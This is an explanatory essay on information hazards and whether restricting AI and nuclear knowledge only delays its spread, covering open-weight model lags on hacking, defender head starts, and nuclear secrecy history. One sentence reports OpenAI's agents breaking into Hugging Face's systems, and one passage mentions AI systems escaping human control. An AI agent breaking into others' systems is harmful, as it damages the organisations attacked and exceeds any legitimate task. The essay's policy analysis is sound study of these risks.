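# Information hazards in AI, and whether restricting knowledge only delays its spread

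## What an information hazard is, and the argument that knowledge spreads anyway

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". This usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. False information also does harm, but Bostrom left it out because most people can already see how.

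People who work on dangerous subjects have long argued over what to publish. Physicists argued about fission and virologists about pathogens. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now argue about their models, some of which can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. The most common objection to withholding knowledge is that it won't work, because somebody else will make the discovery or somebody will leak it. On this view, called the diffusion argument, secrecy only causes a short delay, and society would do better to meet the technology early and in small doses. Parts of the argument are plainly true, but how much follows from them is harder to judge and depends on details that people tend to skip when they say that knowledge spreads "eventually".

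Bostrom's definition covers risks, including those that never lead to harm. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. It suggests the more modest phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. It also corrects the popular misuse of the term to mean only knowledge that harms the person who has it. Bostrom's examples include film spoilers, which fit that description, but the worrying cases are those in which one person's knowledge endangers others.

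Identifying an information hazard does not settle how to respond to it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the information may bring benefits that far outweigh its harms. When a response is needed, it doesn't have to be censorship. A funder can put less money into a line of research, and if partial knowledge is the danger, the remedy may be to publish more. Bostrom also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He ended without choosing between a more selective attitude to research and an unyielding commitment to open inquiry. But he suggested that perhaps the strongest reason for the unyielding commitment is itself an information hazard, because the norm of truthfulness may not survive if scholars allow themselves convenient exceptions.

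### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom classified information hazards both by the information's effect and by how it spreads. How it spreads matters more for the question of restriction, because it determines what a censor would have to stop.

A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a viral sequence or a weapon blueprint, while an idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a "suitably prepared developer" requires. Proof that something is possible is also an idea hazard. A government that has watched a rival set off a nuclear weapon knows the physics works, and can commit money it would otherwise have hesitated to spend.

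An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already in the open literature. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viral attacks, the adversary can infer that viruses are a promising place to look. So the common defence that "it was already public" is weaker than it sounds. Concealment can also draw attention. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s, the book, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller.

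A template hazard involves something that others can imitate even if nobody has written it down. Bostrom's examples include bad role models and the processes and organisational structures that give one firm an advantage over another. A rival who watches how a successful laboratory works may copy its habits without obtaining any documents.

### One advance, several hazards

Suppose a company trains a model that is much better than its predecessors at breaking into computer systems. The company now holds several pieces of information, and each would spread differently.

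The news that an AI model works, even without any details of how, is an idea hazard. It can spread worldwide within hours, and nobody can take it back. Rival developers learn from it that the effort is worth making, but a criminal with a laptop learns very little that he can use.

A benchmark result, meaning a score on a standard test, spreads quickly and shows readers which skill improved and by how much. That makes it an attention hazard, because it can draw attackers' attention to the new capability. It also warns defenders, and there is no obvious way to publish the warning without alerting attackers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes an example. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI showed some of the largest jumps in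 hacking capability that the institute had seen since it began testing. International warnings to defenders followed, which attackers could also read.

A training method is an idea hazard when a paper gives only the outline, and becomes more of a data hazard as the authors add settings, code and datasets. Even with a full description, a reader needs engineers, computing power and a good deal of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Reproducing the method may take months, and many readers will never manage it.

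A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. They are a pure example of a data hazard, because nobody could reconstruct them from news reports, but a single copy is enough for everyone. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whereas users of a closed-weight model can reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. AISI lists several advantages of open weights, including privacy, low cost, a stable tool that no supplier can withdraw, and some kinds of safety research that are impossible without them. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, ban a customer or recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous capabilities.

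Finally, the template is how the company organised its teams, what it tried first, and how it decided that a training run had gone wrong. Staff take this knowledge with them when they change jobs.

News of an AI result spreads fastest but helps an attacker least. The model's weights would help him most, but they hardly spread at all unless someone releases or steals them, and then they spread all at once. "Knowledge spreads" is therefore several claims, one for each kind of knowledge. A company can consistently announce a result and withhold the weights, although the announcement will prompt its rivals to start work on the same thing.

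### The diffusion argument, step by step

Most people who rely on the diffusion argument state only part of it. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. Others can find the knowledge independently. (An empirical claim.)
2. Secrets leak. (An empirical claim.)
3. The cost of reproducing a capability falls over time. (An empirical claim.)
4. Restriction can therefore only delay the spread. (An inference from the claims above.)
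5. The delay costs more than it is worth. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about how to weigh harms against benefits.)
6. Developers should therefore release their work openly, in small steps, so that society can adapt. (An inference, which also needs the unstated empirical premise that small steps do lead society to adapt.)

The boldest version of the argument from independent discovery is what Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford, examines it in *Differential Technology Development*. As he quotes it, the conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban or control technologies, from margarine to encryption and human cloning. Several worked fairly well, but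 he concluded that none was completely effective. He also notes that inventors sometimes independently arrive at the same thing at about the same time, once the preconditions are in place and enough people are interested, though other technologies are known for long periods without being developed.

Bostrom described how a country's weapons research can leak and end up arming its enemies. Spies get the blueprints, opponents see new tactics in use, and the general idea spreads.

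The policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner pointed out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that training the world's best model costs more every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it becomes much cheaper. She wrote that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that measures limiting what AI systems can do, or who may have them, become less feasible as smaller and smaller actors become able to train advanced systems.

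The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a recent version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck for inspectors to control, as nuclear weapons do in enriched uranium. The core techniques are common knowledge, and adversaries, especially states, can match the leading models within months. A government that insisted on nonproliferation, a policy of limiting who obtains a capability, would have to keep adding restrictions. It would start by licensing releases, then restrict open-weight models, then perhaps limit access to capable closed models and what researchers may share. The policy would also depend on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave society with no other protections in place.

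That is a strong case for the first four steps and a fair part of the fifth, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not go on to the sixth. They accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders useful time, and they conclude that governments should invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand misuse of a capability that is already widespread. The security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further towards open release. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that attackers already have capable open models, so restrictions mostly deprive defenders. He would make the best closed models widely available under monitoring and have American laboratories release open weights more aggressively. Toner fully accepts that costs are falling but would still like dangerous capabilities to stay private for a while. These four writers share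 most of the premises but take three different positions on policy, and they disagree mainly about how valuable a delay is.

### How soon, to whom, and what else they need

Locks, quarantines and most of medicine also "only delay" what they are meant to prevent. Delay becomes an objection to a measure when it is too short to be useful or when the measure's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Predicting that knowledge will spread is not enough to show either.

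The conjecture that knowledge eventually spreads holds whether the delay is a few months or more than a century, so it is too vague to plan a defence around. Charles Babbage envisaged a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, about 170 years later, although Sandberg notes that the manufacturing tolerances of Babbage's own day would probably have sufficed. In AI, the delays are measured in months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The research organisation Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. For hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, found the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai,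 at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long-range sea voyages, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics, even though both technologies would still have existed in the end. He and Bostrom call the policy that follows from this differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. The completion conjecture doesn't count against this policy, because it concerns what people will have discovered by the end of history, and most of the harm happens earlier.

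It also matters who gets the knowledge. Knowledge has spread whether it reaches one rival government or becomes a file that anyone can download, but a hospital has much more to fear from the download. According to Sandberg's survey, bans tend to hold where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one authority decides. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives are strong, and where many parties share the decision. Training a frontier AI model resembles the controllable cases, at least in its infrastructure, because it takes an enormous data centre, while running copied weights resembles the cases where bans fail. Toner makes a related distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced systems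 can watch for the biggest clusters. To stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to suppress a fixed level of capability that gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Knowledge alone may not be enough for a biological attack, which also takes materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress. They rightly offer this as a reason to be calmer about AI models. But it also limits the diffusion argument, because a government that has failed to contain the information can still screen orders for synthetic DNA.

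The claim that others will make the discovery anyway can become self-fulfilling if every laboratory acts on it. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask researchers to choose the rule that they would want their whole field to follow. The claim that secrets leak may also be a reason to advance more slowly rather than to release everything. Bostrom raised the possibility that secrets leak faster as the technological gap grows, so that a country can keep its secrets only about one generation of weapons beyond its rivals' level. If so, a leader that races ahead moves both sides faster towards more destructive weapons without lengthening its lead.

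### Lag, head start and the adaptation buffer

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and others having it. Any figure for it depends on which two dates one compares. AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between the two releases. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On long simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of seven months.

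The head start is the part of the lag in which defenders have the capability, or warning of it, and attackers do not. It may be much shorter than the lag. If the developer of a closed model sells access to anyone from the first day, some customers will be attackers, although they will have to get past the model's safeguards. If the developer tells nobody about the model and gives nobody access, defenders get no head start despite the lag. AISI's description of the gap as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems is accurate only to the extent that defenders have that access and use it.

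Toner's essay rests on this argument. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping AI that could be catastrophically misused away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models. She agreed with them about the danger but objected that an indefinite ban on a fixed level of capability would become more invasive and less effective each year. She also thought opponents of such bans should do more than show that nonproliferation would fail, because that "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem".

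Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some of the preparation uses AI, such as building the newest models into security software before attackers have anything comparable, but much of it does not. Toner's list, which she calls a non-expert's sketch, includes training critical infrastructure operators, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

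Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new capabilities private for some months or years, which delays its end. Forecasters can also lengthen it by making it begin earlier, because it begins as soon as somebody can confidently predict a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

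*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes more systematically how people might use the time gained by delay. They can discourage the dangerous use, for instance by law, block or soften the initial harm, or limit the damage that follows. It predicts that some of this will happen by default, but not enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes society's preparedness part of the release decision, so a model may be too dangerous to release into one society but acceptable in another that has prepared for it.

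One approach is for the leading AI developers to defend everyone, since they will always have the stronger model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats this as a serious option, but adds that where a capability strongly favours attack, even a better and more widely deployed model may not be enough. The offence–defence balance is how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. Toner thinks the approach will work to some extent in some cases.

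She attaches large caveats to the proposal. The buffer may be too short, or the preparations too hard. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. If several such threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also does not extend the argument to the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, because societies have dealt with new tools in bad hands by adapting over time, and they have no experience of machines cleverer than themselves. The measured lags have also shrunk since she wrote. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking, while the models it tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind.

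### An illustrative calculation

The effect of a delay depends heavily on who has access during it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new AI capability exposes 100 weaknesses in the world's software. Each unfixed weakness causes one unit of harm per month while attackers have the capability. Once defenders have the capability, they fix 20% of the remaining weaknesses each month.

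If the developer releases the capability to everyone at once, the harm is 100 units in the first month, 80 in the second, 64 in the third, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ 0.2, or 500 units. In general, the total is the number of weaknesses left when attackers arrive, divided by the share defenders fix each month.

| Who has the capability | Weaknesses left when attackers get it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
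| Everyone, immediately | 100 | 500 |
| Nobody for five months, then everyone | 100 | 500, starting five months later |
| Defenders alone for five months, then everyone | about 33 | about 164 |
| Defenders alone, but attackers catch up after two months | 64 | 320 |

Withholding the capability from everyone only delays the harm here, as the diffusion argument predicts. Giving defenders exclusive access for five months removes two thirds of the harm, even though attackers still get the capability eventually. Even a head start that ends early, after two months, is worth having. If defenders had exclusive access for the full lag that AISI measured, total harm would range from 205 units for a four-month lag to 105 units for a seven-month lag.

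The second row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that defenders can do nothing without the capability itself. Much of what Toner recommends requires only a warning. If a warning alone let defenders fix 5% of the remaining weaknesses each month, the total would fall to about 387 after five months of withholding.

The other rows flatter restriction, because the table omits three things.

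The table counts only harm, so one thing it leaves out is the benefit the public loses while it waits. With these numbers, a five-month head start would still be worthwhile unless the public lost more than about 67 units of benefit a month. In practice that loss is hard to estimate, and the people who go without may be hospitals and small firms that need to find weaknesses in their own systems.

A restricted group of defenders is also small, and will probably fix things more slowly than the whole world would. That doesn't make restriction worse than immediate release as long as attackers are shut out, but it can once they catch up. Suppose that the restricted group fixes only 5% a month, that attackers catch up after two months, and that the developer keeps everyone else waiting until the end of the fifth. The total is then about 644 units, well above the 500 from releasing at once. Saxe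 fears roughly this outcome, and there is some evidence that defenders outside the restricted group matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks such cases prove less than they seem to, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. If he is right, 20% a month is an optimistic rate for many of the places that most need protecting, whoever has the model.

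The last omission is the claim that weaker public versions prompt people to build defences against the stronger ones to come, which the case for gradual open release depends on. OpenAI has long defended its own releases this way, calling the approach iterative deployment. If an earlier, weaker model had already prompted defenders to fix a third of the 100 weaknesses, releasing the strong one immediately would cause about 333 units of harm instead of 500, without anyone having to keep a secret. But the weaker model would have done some harm of its own in the meantime. The gain also depends on people acting on a mild threat and fixing the same weaknesses that the stronger model would have attacked.

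## Nuclear weapons: the knowledge spread, and few states built the bomb

In 1939, before any government had a bomb project, physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb were already arguing about whether to publish their findings or keep them secret. Most of what they tried to hide came out over the following decades through journals, spies, an official history and a political magazine, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

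### The self-censorship of 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about this since 1933, when he realised that if a neutron striking an atom could knock out two more, each of those could strike another atom, and the resulting chain reaction would release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Britain's leading physicists suspected Szilard of wanting money from his patent and found secrecy alien to science. They also thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

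News that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a splitting atom would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions.

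On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the rival group in Paris, suggesting that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. But he said the letter was only background to a cable he might send later. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. After German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the group's papers, and Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but editors would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington laboratory doing similar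 work promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as they could tell, only two refugees were promoting. Nor did they believe that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. An American news service had added to their reluctance by wrongly reporting that the Washington laboratory had already made their discovery. In April the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

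Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, since two groups had made the central discovery within weeks of each other. But they were the only two groups then doing that kind of experiment, and a few laboratories can coordinate when a whole profession can't. Joliot-Curie might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to him.

The second attempt, in 1940, was more successful. The physicist Gregory Breit asked American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. (Weart dates this to about June, and the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates the proposal to April.) The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, with a promise of later publication under the original date. Within a few weeks it had stopped the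 publication of sensitive American work on fission, although the United States was not at war and the government took no part.

By then fission, the release of neutrons and the kind of uranium involved were all public. The committee and its allies mainly protected the next steps. Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the element now called plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists then published the first step towards making it, without noticing the connection to bombs. Other Berkeley researchers discovered plutonium that December and wrote it up for a journal, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021).

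### Withheld measurements and suspicious silence

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists made their own measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

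Weart suggests that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, has argued that German army officials learned that purer graphite would work and still chose heavy water because they expected it to cost less. Michael Aaron Dennis also writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Germany had decided by about October 1941 not to attempt an industrial bomb programme. So the secrecy probably left a German mistake about graphite uncorrected, but is hard to credit with preventing a German bomb. It also left British and French scientists, who were on the same side as the Americans, regarding graphite as unpromising.

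Secrecy can itself spread an idea hazard. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and that the leading researchers' names had disappeared from them. He concluded that the United States was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. His inference added to what the Soviet government already knew from spies, though its importance is sometimes exaggerated. Soviet intelligence had learned of Western bomb research by September 1941, as the Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995).

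### An official history and a spy

The United States published Smyth's history in August 1945, within days of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, attributes the decision partly to a wish for informed public debate and partly to a fear of lurid speculation. Smyth explained in general terms how the Americans had produced their bomb materials, but left out the more complicated of the two bomb designs. Foreign governments could learn from the book which broad approaches had worked, so the Soviet Union could concentrate on one bomb material at first, whereas the Americans had developed two in parallel.

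Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviet Union much better information than a book. In June 1945 he passed Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing, but still took until August 1949, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said later that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Most historians think espionage saved one or two years. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, thought the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying.

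What may be the most valuable technical leak in history saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, mainly because the country had to create an atomic industry with or without the drawings. Britain's experience suggests that the drawings were also less useful than one might expect. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote down from memory how the bomb went together. Britain still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to produce what it had intended as a copy, and changed the design along the way.

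### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how much protection their secrets still gave. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a bomb using only public literature. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because analysts had stopped guessing which country would get the bomb next and wrote instead about an unspecified "Nth" country.

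The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment. The team had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that would noticeably improve a small country's position in the world. Its members could use the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical support, but not classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal anything by their expression. They chose the harder of the two known designs, partly because it interested them more. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

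In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials around the country, and learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

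This is strong evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design had mostly stopped working within about twenty years, but weaker evidence about who could build a bomb. Frank said that not just any three physicists would have managed it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also didn't have to make the explosive material or assemble anything. The report assumed that a country would have a laboratory, explosives plants and workshops, and estimated that plutonium production facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

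The Department of Energy still withholds most of the report, including its list of sources, although every one of those sources was public. Withholding the list makes sense if the danger is an attention hazard, because the list would show a bomb designer which public sources were useful and save a lot of reading.

### *United States v. Progressive*

The next public test of the government's nuclear secrecy concerned the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than an atomic bomb and needs one to set it off. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article by Howard Morland, an activist with little training in physics, on how the hydrogen bomb works. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia entries, including one by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the design.

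The government sued, and in March a federal judge barred publication. Sympathisers started looking for the secret. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn.

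The lawsuit delayed publication by about six months, but in MacKenzie's account it backfired, because it drew far more attention to Morland's guesses than the magazine could have and implicitly confirmed some of them. The attempt to suppress *Spycatcher* also drew attention to the book. The damage from Morland's article was probably limited, though, because countries without an atomic bomb had little use for it and countries with one already had experienced weapons designers.

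### What A. Q. Khan sold

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan contributed more to the spread of nuclear weapons than any magazine did. In the 1970s he worked for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations, and took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Enrichment can also turn natural uranium into bomb material. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya a bomb design.

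Two of his customers, Iran and North Korea, had engineers and persisted for years, and they went on to enrich uranium on a large scale. Libya, another customer, paid for a nearly complete weapons complex, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have run it, and the country gave up its programme in 2003. Pakistan itself reportedly received a tested bomb design from China and still took several years to master it.

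Khan's case is the best evidence here for the diffusion argument. One well-placed employee got around controls that several governments had agreed on. He sold machines and parts as well as designs, so he also weakened the controls on bomb material.

### Nine states instead of twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them.

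Kennedy's warning doesn't prove that twenty states would otherwise have built the bomb. He was citing the danger to argue for a treaty restricting nuclear tests. Governments did act, so the forecast may have been wrong partly because people believed it.

The most important obstacle has been getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The Americans employed as many as 45,000 people to build their plutonium reactors, and MacKenzie reports that their uranium plant used more electricity in 1945 than Canada generated during the whole war. Later methods are cheaper, but they still require special equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell, and buildings, which inspectors or spies can find.

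Many countries that could afford all this have chosen not to. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons work. These measures worked by changing whether governments wanted the bomb, or what they would have to give up to get it, and did not require keeping physics secret.

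### Skill that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is a less obvious obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designers need so much of it that the world could partly lose the ability to make the bomb. If every country stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the textbooks would survive, but anyone starting again would have to repeat something like the original invention. MacKenzie suggests a gap of about two generations.

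Their first evidence is that the physicists at Los Alamos badly underestimated their task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory were for a few dozen people. It ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of their difficulties were in engineering.

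They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that their computer models, some with a million lines of code, could not replace judgement. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25% of it. Dennis adds that the national laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer, and that the country had only about fifty designers with this judgement even at the height of the Cold War.

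The last part of the evidence is how long later countries took, even with help.

| Country | Help with design | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Detailed description from Fuchs | 4 years (1945–49) |
| Britain | Its own staff had worked at Los Alamos | 5 years (1947–52) |
| France | No known design to copy | About 6 years (1954–60) |
| China | Some shredded Soviet papers, still legible | About 9 years (1955–64) |
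| Iraq | Public literature and purchased equipment | No bomb after some 15 years (mid-1970s–1991) |

The table is less conclusive than it looks, because these countries were making fissile material as well as designing weapons, and nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Israel also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. MacKenzie admits both points, and adds that the designers he interviewed might have exaggerated the value of experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests.

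Uninvention faces more fundamental objections. Everyone would still know that the bomb works, which would save a later programme from many false starts. Nuclear power stations and makers of conventional explosives would keep many of the relevant skills alive. And a government or terrorist group that already had fissile material might settle for a crude weapon, which could need much less skill than anything the established programmes built. MacKenzie concedes all of this and says nobody can rule out the crude weapon. He still expects that if no bomb designers were left, other people would have more time to notice a new programme.

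Machines can also take over work that once required skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which once depended on a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy equipment that does it. Computers and commercial machine tools have also replaced skill in parts of bomb-making, though Iraq bought a great deal of equipment and still lacked people who could use it well. An editorial in Nature reports a suggestion that the barrier of tacit knowledge is eroding in biology too.

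Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The evidence supports this better than it supports the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Livermore's designers had full access to Los Alamos's written knowledge in the early 1950s, and their first two tests still failed. They learned, and later designed much of the American arsenal.

### What the secrecy achieved

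Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) is a history of American nuclear secrecy. The title is a legal term for information about nuclear weapons, fissile material and nuclear energy, as D'Agostino (2021) explains in *Alex Wellerstein pulls back the curtain on nuclear secrecy*. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it. Livermore therefore had to give its young physicists security clearances for a design they had not yet invented.

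The secrecy policy was first a way to protect the American monopoly and later a way to slow the spread of weapons to other states, according to a note on the book by PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo. The monopoly lasted four years. It is harder to say how much secrecy slowed other states, because most of them were also short of fissile material. Secrecy probably delayed some programmes by making them repeat experiments, but it would have achieved little without controls on material and equipment.

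Nuclear secrecy also had costs at home. For decades, officials concealed experiments that exposed people to radiation. Wellerstein, interviewed by Hall in *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, warned of a "group think bubble", because politicians can avoid hard questions about nuclear weapons by calling the subject too sensitive to discuss. The National Security Archive has spent years fighting excessive secrecy, but still finds it difficult to object to special protection for weapon designs. These positions are compatible, because a government can keep weapon designs secret and still allow debate about whether to have the weapons.

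### Whether AI has a fissile material

If controls on material were the main reason few states built the bomb, similar controls on AI would need a material to target, and the best candidate is the advanced chip. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips or more to train a leading model. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands supplies. A large data centre is also hard to hide. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply the same reasoning in proposing to track such chips. Chips also matter after training, since someone with a stolen model can run a few copies on one server but needs a data centre to run a million.

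But chips do a different job from uranium. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so a country that steals a blueprint, or even a finished bomb, still needs more material for each bomb it builds. AI developers have to train a model only once, because anyone with the weights can copy them. Chips are therefore closer to an enrichment plant than to enriched uranium, except that the weights they produce can be sent over the internet.

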